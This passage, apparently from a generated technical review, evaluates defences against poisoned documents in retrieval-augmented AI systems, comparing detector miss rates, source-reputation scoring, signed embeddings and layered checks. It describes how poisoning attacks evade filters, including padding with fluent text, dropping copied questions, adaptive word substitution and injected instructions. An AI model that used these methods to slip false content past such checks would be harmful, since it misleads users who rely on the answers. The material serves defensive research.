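|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGuard | 0.953 | 0.758 | 0.191 | 0.763 |
| Kumar and Sahaym's classifier | 1.000 | 0.990 | 0.015 | 0.118 |
| Perplexity | 0.773 | 0.729 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Looks only for the question | 1.000 | 0.718 | 0.000 | 0.882 |

When the poisoned documents didn't include a copy of the question, Cheng and colleagues' RAGuard missed about three quarters of them instead of a fifth. Its false-positive rate hardly changed (6.5% and 6.1%), so the additional misses didn't come from a more lenient threshold. Detection declined less for TrustRAG and RAGDefender because the five poisoned passages still resembled one another.

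Kumar and Sahaym's classifier still seems to have worked, but they attribute much of its success to the passages being short. As described earlier, it did no better than guessing on genuine passages of normal length with one fact changed.

The main cue the classifier relies on also differs between collections. On medical text, removing the question raised the classifier's miss rate by 0.9 percentage points, while padding the documents to a normal length raised it by 98.3. On financial text, the increases were 42.1 and 1.4 points, respectively. Someone who removed only the question would wrongly conclude that the classifier is robust on medical text.

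### A good ranking with a useless threshold

The padding experiment also shows that a detector can rank documents well and still catch almost none of the poisoned ones. When Kumar and Sahaym padded the poisoned medical documents with shuffled words, as in their DRS test, their classifier had an AUROC of 0.953 (the same as RAGuard's figure above, by coincidence) but missed 98.6% of them at its normal threshold. The share of planted documents that reached the language model rose from zero to 94%.

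This is possible because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose a detector flags everything above 0.5. In the original test, poisoned documents score about 0.99 and clean ones at most 0.10. After padding, the poisoned documents score 0.20. They still rank above every clean document, so the AUROC is 1, but the detector flags none of them.

A lower threshold recovers part of the loss. At a false-positive rate of 5%, the classifier missed 32.1% of the padded documents. But that rate would produce 50,000 false flags in a store of one million documents, so the classifier's remaining ability to rank documents is of little use at that scale.

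A threshold set from the scores of clean documents should be safer than a fixed value such as 0.5, because it doesn't depend on how high the poisoned documents in training scored. When Kumar and Sahaym added such a threshold, the miss rate on documents padded with ordinary medical sentences fell from 98.3% to a still high 75.0%, and the false-positive rate rose by about 1.5 percentage points.

The main cause was that the classifier had learned to treat short documents as poisoned. A version retrained without length as an input missed only 2.6% of the documents padded with shuffled words, and a classifier made of decision trees missed none even with length included. The collapse is therefore a fault of one classifier that others may not share. But when Kumar and Sahaym removed both the question and the unusual length, the original classifier's AUROC fell to 0.503 and the tree version's to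 0.571. Both are close to the 0.5 of a random ranking, so changing the threshold would not help.

The shuffled words were a control. Padding a document with ordinary medical sentences adds both length and fluent, relevant text, and either could raise the miss rate. Shuffling the words keeps the length and vocabulary but removes the meaning. With ordinary sentences, a perplexity filter missed 36.1% of the documents and RAGuard missed 51.9%. With shuffled words, neither missed any. The fluent text, rather than the added length, had hidden the poisoned part by lowering the average perplexity. Kumar and Sahaym had attributed the perplexity result to length in an earlier draft, but withdrew that claim after this control.

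In 12 of 26 combinations of collection and attack, three threshold rules, two of them cost-based, made the same decision on every document because nearly all scores were close to 0 or 1. These tests were too easy to show which rule is better. Scores were more spread out on legal documents padded to a different length, where a cost-based threshold lowered the miss rate from 6.3% to 3.6% but raised the false-positive rate from 4.1% to 8.1%.

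### How far these results reach

Each combination of collection and attack had only 40 test questions. A filter that made no mistakes on 40 independent questions could still fail on up to 7% of questions in general. The four collections had between 21,000 and 34,000 documents, and all the main tests used the same small encoder. A larger encoder might separate some of these documents better.

Except for TrustRAG's first stage and RAGDefender, Kumar and Sahaym tested only their own versions of published defences, which may contain errors like the one they corrected in DRS. They also generated most of the poisoned documents from published templates. The Natural Questions test uses the original attack's passages instead, so its result for the copied question is the most convincing part of the study.

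The two checks can identify a test that is too easy, but they predict individual results poorly. Kumar and Sahaym tested 90 combinations of collection, attack and defence, comparing the cue in each test set with the effect of removing it. The predicted direction of the effect was wrong for 40 of them. A test set that passes both checks can still contain a cue that neither measures, such as a phrase that appears in every poisoned document.

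### A test procedure

Someone who builds a trust score, or has to judge a claim for one, can test it in this order:

1. Run several kinds of attack.
2. Remove obvious cues, first one at a time and then together.
3. Give the attacker knowledge of the defence and let the attacker adapt.
4. Confirm that the store still retrieves the altered documents and that they still contain the false claim.
5. Record the miss rate and the false-positive rate at the threshold intended for use.
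6. Measure the effect on answers, both with and without an attack.

For the first step, RAG Security Bench is a useful comparison. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) built it from 13 published attacks and seven defences in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. Some attacks plant a false answer, some make the system refuse to answer a question, and some make it refuse whenever a chosen phrase appears. The table shows how often four of the attacks succeeded on Natural Questions.

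| Attack | No defence | Perplexity filter | Vector-length filter | TrustRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 62% | 60% | 61% | 5% |
| Direct injection | 94% | 94% | 94% | 3% |
| CorruptRAG | 88% | 89% | 89% | 4% |
| Jamming (causes refusals) | 87% | 88% | 87% | 1% |

The perplexity and vector-length filters had almost no effect, which fits the earlier results for fluent text and for stores that use cosine similarity. TrustRAG did very well on this benchmark, but Kumar and Sahaym list it among the eight evaluations whose poisoned documents contain the question. The benchmark also uses existing attacks that nobody adapted to TrustRAG, so it covers the first step better than the second and third.

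How well a defence appears to work depends on the attack used to test it. InstructRAG, which has the language model explain how the documents support its answer, cut the success rate of the jamming attack from 87% to zero but reduced PoisonedRAG's only from 62% to 57%. Tests of an embedding-based score should include attacks that leave little trace among the vectors, such as a single document, a group of documents whose embeddings are spread out, and a genuine passage with one fact changed.

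The collection also affects the outcome. Zhang and colleagues made two larger versions of each collection by adding documents that support the correct answers. Without any defence, PoisonedRAG's success rate on Natural Questions fell from 62% on the original collection to 11% on the first larger version and 3% on the largest. A filter that did nothing would seem excellent if it were tested only on the largest version, so every test needs a result without a defence for comparison.

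### An attacker who adapts

*TRIS* (Bin Munir, Ononto and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four levels of attacker knowledge. At level 0, the attacker doesn't know about the defence. At level 1, the attacker knows how it works but not its settings. A level 2 attacker also knows which encoder the filter uses to compare documents, and a level 3 attacker knows everything, including the thresholds. *TRIS* tests its own filter at levels 0 and 1.

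The filter, TRIS, re-encodes the retrieved documents with a second encoder and keeps the largest cluster. It then removes documents whose opening words overlap too much with the question. Against documents that copy the question, these two steps reduced attack success on Natural Questions to 3%. When a level 1 attacker paraphrased the question, attack success was 32%, compared with 45% without a defence. An optional check by a language model lowered attack success to 15% but added 16 to 19 seconds per question.

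Kumar and Sahaym tested a more persistent attacker against their own classifier. The attacker started from genuine passages with one fact changed, then replaced words, checking up to 500 times per document whether the classifier would admit it. The classifier's miss rate rose from 3.0% to 97.7%. The same documents raised RAGuard's miss rate from 16.2% to 89.7%, even though the attacker had never tested them on RAGuard. An attacker who did so could probably raise RAGuard's miss rate further.

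An attacker making these attempts needs some way to find out whether a document reached the language model. With a public chatbot, the attacker can upload a document and ask about it. This would be much harder with a private system, though an insider could still do it.

### From a missed document to a changed answer

Evasion doesn't matter if the altered document no longer appears in the results. When Kumar and Sahaym removed both cues from the medical documents, their classifier missed all of those that the store retrieved. But the store retrieved only 18% of them for their target questions, so at most 18% of the planted documents could influence an answer. The share that reaches the model is

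share reaching the model = share retrieved × miss rate

For the persistent attacker, this was 0.870 × 0.977, or 85%. The word changes reduced retrieval somewhat, but not nearly enough to make the attack fail.

Bin Munir and colleagues found that planted documents were retrieved almost as often when they paraphrased the question as when they copied it. On Natural Questions, an average of 4.97 of the five planted documents remained in the top 50 with paraphrasing, compared with all five with copying. This test is lenient because many systems retrieve only five or ten documents, and a document can drop from 3rd place to 30th without leaving the top 50.

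The number of retrieved documents can also affect how the filter works. With five documents instead of 50, TRIS had too few to form reliable clusters, and the attack succeeded for 85 to 93% of questions. A test should therefore retrieve the same number of documents as the real system.

Attack success also doesn't measure how many legitimate documents a filter removes. In the tests with paraphrased questions, the clustering step of TRIS removed an average of 17 of the 50 documents retrieved for each Natural Questions query. At most five of the 50 were poisoned, so on average the step removed at least 12 of about 45 legitimate ones, or more than a quarter. Bin Munir and colleagues don't report this as a false-positive rate, and they say that measuring one for production use still requires tests on full collections.

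Defences should be compared at the same false-positive rate, or at least with fair settings for each. Bin Munir and colleagues first compared TRIS with TrustRAG with TrustRAG's language-model check switched off. When the check was on, the two defences were indistinguishable against adaptive attacks, and the researchers withdrew their claim of an advantage. The second comparison used only 30 questions, so each question changes a result by 3.3 percentage points.

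Finally, the defender should measure accuracy when an attack is absent or fails. Zhang and colleagues' benchmark happens to include such a case. The Phantom attack is meant to cause refusals, but on Natural Questions the system never retrieved its documents and, without a defence, answered 99% of the questions correctly. With TrustRAG switched on, accuracy fell to 82%. Since the attack had failed, the defence itself must have caused most of the loss.

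## Adding evidence the embedding does not carry

When an attacker alters one number in a genuine article, the embedding barely changes, and no threshold can recover information the vector doesn't contain. The defender needs other evidence, such as who supplied the document, whether anyone has changed it since, and whether other documents or the language model contradict it.

### Who supplied the document

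Provenance is most useful for natural hubs, because a gate based on hub rate flags most of them. If 95% of the 862 hubs that Pathak and Sharma's gate flagged came from trusted sources and the gate released those, about 43 would remain for review. Provenance can also help with an edited article, because a suspicious source is still suspicious when the text looks normal.

A policy that relies on provenance alone, rejecting every document from an untrusted source, also rejects all the legitimate documents from those sources. Pathak and Sharma point out that to keep the false-positive rate to 1%, a defender must therefore already trust at least 99% of benign sources. A closed company archive might meet this requirement, but a store that gets 10% of its legitimate documents from new contributors would reject that 10%. The policy would also admit a poisoned document from a trusted account that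 an attacker has taken over.

### Updating a source's reliability

Instead of a fixed list, Kumar and Sahaym keep a running record for each source. The number a represents confirmed poisoned documents and b confirmed legitimate ones. A new source starts with a and b in the proportions of the assumed base rate π₀. Each confirmed document changes the record:

confirmed bad: a becomes 0.995a + 1, and b becomes 0.98b

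confirmed good: a becomes 0.995a, and b becomes 0.98b + 1

Old evidence fades, and good evidence fades faster than bad. The record then gives a multiplier κ, which is 1 for a new source:

κ = (a/b) / (π₀/(1 − π₀))

The multiplier κ scales the harm ratio ρ in the blocking rule given earlier, so the threshold becomes 1/(1 + ρκ). The example below uses ρ = 20, a base rate of 5% and a starting record worth ten documents.

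| Stage | a | b | κ | Block above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New source | 0.50 | 9.50 | 1.00 | 4.8% |
| After 30 good documents | 0.43 | 27.91 | 0.29 | 14.6% |
| After one bad document | 1.43 | 27.35 | 0.99 | 4.8% |
| After a second bad document | 2.42 | 26.80 | 1.72 | 2.8% |
| After 30 more good documents | 2.08 | 37.35 | 1.06 | 4.5% |

A document with an estimated 10% probability of being poisoned gets in after the first 30 good documents, but not after the first bad one. Kumar and Sahaym also keep κ between 0.25 and 20. With ρ = 20, the threshold cannot exceed 16.7%, so a document that is probably poisoned according to other evidence stays out even after a perfect record.

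The assumed base rate strongly affects how quickly a source loses its good standing. In the simulation, a source with a long clean record fell back to the level of a new one after three confirmed bad documents at a base rate of 5%, but only after 19 at a base rate of 34.3%. An attacker can also mix good and bad documents and still keep a better standing than a new source in the long run, as long as fewer than 11.5% of the documents are bad at the higher base rate, or fewer than 1.3% at the lower one. At the lower rate, an honest source would also lose its standing if reviewers wrongly marked more than 1.3% of its documents as bad.

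These numbers describe how the rule behaves and don't measure detection. In the experiments, the source's identity revealed exactly which documents were poisoned, so Kumar and Sahaym claim no detection benefit. The rule updates a source's standing only from confirmed cases, so if a reviewer approves an article with a false number, the source's standing improves. An attacker with a bad record can start again under a new name unless the identity system prevents it.

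An AI agent's memory needs the same kind of record. If an agent saves a note from a hostile web page, the note's risk score should start from the page's record rather than the agent's, and rise if someone later finds that the page was false. The signals that MemShield and MEMSAD use wouldn't reveal that a single, ordinary-looking note came from an unreliable page.

### Signed embeddings

Wanger proposes VectorPin, a scheme that attaches a small signed record to each embedding. The record holds the encoder's name, the time, a hash of the text and a hash of the vector. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the data changes. Anyone with the signer's public key can recompute the hashes and check the signature.

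The check reports a changed vector, a changed text, a different encoder name and an unknown signer as separate results. A changed vector suggests tampering, while a changed text may only mean that someone updated the article without signing it again.

The system can detect the change to the *Chicago Fire* article only if it happens after the text is stored. If someone changes 23 episodes to 24 in the stored text, the text hash no longer matches. But if the attacker edits the wiki page before the system collects it, the system signs the false sentence and every check succeeds.

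Wanger lists other limits. Someone who steals the signing key can produce valid signatures for anything. An attacker can also copy a complete signed record into another collection, for example to put last year's price list among this year's. To prevent this, the operator has to include the record and collection identifiers in the signed fields, which is optional in the current version. A dishonest publisher could also sign vectors that don't match their texts. Users of the dataset can detect this by re-encoding a sample of the texts.

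For earlier stages, Wanger recommends existing standards such as in-toto, which signs each step of a processing pipeline, and C2PA, which records the origin and edits of media files. These extend a document's recorded history further back, but they don't check its claims either.

### What vector databases offer

Wanger's May 2026 survey, based on vendors' documentation, found that commonly used products control who can access the data but not what it contains. Qdrant, Pinecone, Weaviate, Milvus and Chroma all offer user permissions and encrypted connections. Pinecone and Weaviate log access by default, Qdrant and Milvus can log it, and Chroma doesn't. The pgvector extension inherits these features from the PostgreSQL database it runs in. They don't apply to FAISS because it is a software library.

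None of the seven systems checks the vectors themselves by default. Wanger has an interest in this conclusion as the developer of VectorPin. The survey also doesn't cover checks that operators build themselves, such as filtering by the source recorded with each vector.

The security organisation OWASP publishes a list of the ten main risks for applications built on language models. According to *Trustworthy RAG*, the 2025 edition includes data and model poisoning as well as misinformation. The list can justify building such checks, but citing it doesn't show that a product detects poisoned documents.

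### Comparing documents with the answer

The Trust Index in *Trustworthy RAG*, published in August 2026, combines three measurements:

T = 0.40F + 0.35C + 0.25(1 − P)

F measures how well the retrieved documents support the generated answer, according to a model trained to predict whether one text implies another. C measures how consistent the documents are with one another. P estimates the probability of poisoning from five signals: suspicious phrases, odd formatting, contradictions within a document, contradictions between documents, and an embedding far from the average of the retrieved set. The system treats a result with T below 0.5 as untrusted.

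Because P has a weight of only 0.25, the other terms in T could outweigh a strong warning from P. The system therefore reduces T further when P exceeds 0.70. At P = 0.9, for example, it multiplies T by 0.733, which lowers a score of 0.59 to 0.43.

The main test used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer wrongly. Each run had 100 cases, 15 of them with a poisoned source document.

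| Change to the document | Poisoned cases caught | Average drop in T |
|---|---|---|
| Added instruction to the model | 100% | 0.498 |
| Added contradiction | 53% | 0.311 |
| Misleading qualifiers | 20% | 0.149 |
| Name or number replaced | 0% | 0.053 |
| Mixture of all four | 40% | 0.225 |

On the mixture, the system flagged six of the 15 poisoned cases and no clean ones. Its reported accuracy of 91% is only six points above the 85% that a system that trusted everything would score. With only 15 poisoned cases, the individual percentages are rough, but their order is plausible because the changes at the top of the table leave visible traces in the text.

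In a second test, on 40 rules for writing secure software, the system caught seven of 12 replaced names or numbers. But the reported precision implies that it also flagged 17 of 68 clean cases, a false-positive rate of 25%. On FEVER, a collection of claims to verify, its accuracy was 73%, again against 85% for trusting everything. The language model also affected the results, because Qwen 3.5 phrased its answers more cautiously than Llama 3.3, which lowered F and caused more than 20 false alarms per run.

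The formula can also give a high T when an attack succeeds completely. If every retrieved document contains the same false number and the model repeats it, the documents support both the answer and each other, so F and C could both be 1. With P at 0.32, about the average for replaced facts, T would be 0.92. The test didn't measure how often models repeat false claims, so it doesn't show how common this is.

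### Layered checks in TRIS

TRIS, a filter by Bin Munir and colleagues, adds a check against the model's own knowledge to the clustering and wording checks described earlier. The model answers the question without any documents, then summarises the relevant content of each document and compares it with its own answer. The filter drops a document only if the two clearly conflict and the document gives no sign of a legitimate update, and it keeps the document if the model is unsure.

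The table shows attack success on Natural Questions with different combinations of checks. In the first attack, each document begins with the question. In the second, it begins with tokens that HotFlip selected to match the encoder.

| Checks in use | Question copied | HotFlip tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | about 74% |
| Clustering | 33% | 57% |
| Wording | 4% | about 71% |
| Model's knowledge | 68% | about 71% |
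| Clustering and wording | 3% | 53% |
| Clustering and knowledge | 11% | 28% |
| All three | 9% | 28% |

The wording check stops nearly all copied questions but hardly affects HotFlip documents. The knowledge check has no effect on its own, but it halves the success of the HotFlip attack when used after clustering. Adding the knowledge check to the other two checks made the defence against copied questions slightly worse. Bin Munir and colleagues attribute this to the removal of clean documents whose wording differs from the model's.

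The second encoder that TRIS uses for clustering did not clearly add independent evidence. When the researchers used the retrieval encoder for clustering too, attack success was nearly the same on Natural Questions (33% instead of 32%), and the rise from 44% to 53% on HotpotQA could be due to chance. A second encoder also represents what a text is about, so it may be no better at revealing a changed fact.

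The knowledge check can contradict a false fact only if the model has learned the correct one. On ten questions about events after its training, the model returned no verdict on any document, so it wrongly removed none. But the same behavior leaves a company's private facts unprotected. The check also makes an exception for legitimate updates, which CorruptRAG's false updates could exploit.

To save time, TRIS can run the knowledge check only when the first two checks disagree. But a well-written false document may pass both, and TRIS would then skip the only check that could contradict it.

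### Limiting each passage's influence

In *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (2024), RobustRAG has the model read each passage, or each small group of passages, separately instead of trying to identify the poisoned one. The model is instructed to reply "I don't know" if it finds nothing relevant, and the system ignores passages for which this reply is likely. In one version, the system then combines the next-token probabilities from the remaining passages and checks whether the most likely token is far enough ahead of the second.

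When the model reads each passage separately, a poisoned passage cannot change how it interprets a clean one. Suppose the system adds up the token probabilities from each passage, and the clean passages give the correct token a total of 3.4 and a false token 0.2. Each poisoned passage can add at most 1 to the false token's total. Three poisoned passages could raise that total to 3.2, which is still below 3.4, but four could raise it to 4.2.

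This kind of guarantee holds only if the number of poisoned passages stays below a limit, which depends on how many clean passages contain the answer. In the earlier question about Kasper Schmeichel's father, only one of the five clean documents gave the correct title, so a single poisoned document could match its influence. If ten planted documents fill the top 10 results, the system retrieves no clean passages to counter them.

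Bin Munir and colleagues tested a simplified version of RobustRAG that combines keywords instead of probabilities. With five poisoned documents among 50, attack success was 2% on Natural Questions and 1% on HotpotQA. Accuracy on HotpotQA was only 5%, probably in part because its questions need facts from several documents. But that figure is unreliable, because a smaller test of 30 questions gave 53% at the same setting. In the smaller test, a better threshold raised accuracy to 67%, with attack success at 3%. Reading the passages separately took 31 to 36 model calls per question.

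### When several checks fail together

Adding checks helps less if they all depend on the same assumption. RobustRAG and the Trust Index both favour claims that several documents share, so both can fail against coordinated documents. The clustering filters instead treat close similarity as a warning. If a defender adds a clustering score to the Trust Index, five near-identical false documents could gain as many points for consistency as they lose for similarity.

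Kumar and Sahaym's source multiplier likewise assumes that a document's source is unrelated to its other evidence, both among poisoned documents and among legitimate ones. An attacker breaks this assumption by using a taken-over account for the most carefully disguised documents. The defender should therefore test the combined score on such cases and let at least some individual checks trigger a review whatever the score.

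### One document's path through a combined system

Pathak and Sharma suggest adding provenance to their gate but didn't build the combined system. The following example combines parts that researchers have tested only separately. An attacker takes over a reseller's account that has 30 documents confirmed as good. They then submit a copy of a manufacturer's article about a new router, with the support phone number replaced by their own.

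At admission, the system records the account, the time and the claimed origin, encodes the article, and signs the text, vector and record identifier together. The wording is normal and the store has no other article on the router, so the perplexity and near-duplicate checks find nothing. But the article is general enough to rank in the top 10 for six sentinel queries, and the gate's limit is four. The gate takes this limit from a separate baseline that changes slowly, so the attacker can't raise the limit by flooding the store with documents.

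The article goes into quarantine. Most documents that exceed the limit are useful general pages, and the account has a good record, with κ at 0.29. A policy that releases such documents automatically would admit this one. Comparing the article with the manufacturer's website first would reveal the false number but would delay its release. Suppose the operator accepts the risk and releases it.

A customer then asks for the support number. The signature is valid, and a single poisoned document does not form a cluster that could be removed. The system has the model read the five retrieved passages separately. Four contain no number and the fifth contains the false one, so a simple vote would return it. However, the operator requires two independent sources for answers that could cause serious harm, such as telephone numbers or drug doses. The system therefore withholds the number and sends the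 article to a reviewer.

The reviewer should check a source outside the store, because everything inside it is consistent with the false number. The manufacturer's website lists a different number, so the reviewer confirms that the article is poisoned.

To remove the article, the system deletes all its chunks, any saved answers based on it and any notes that agents made from it, and restores the bars for the sentinel queries. The retrieval log shows which earlier customers may have received the number. The confirmed case raises the account's κ from 0.29 to 0.99, which still leaves it as trusted as a new account. Since someone else now controls the account, the operator should suspend it and check its other recent documents by hand. Keeping the hash of the deleted text blocks exact copies, but the attacker can avoid this by changing a word.
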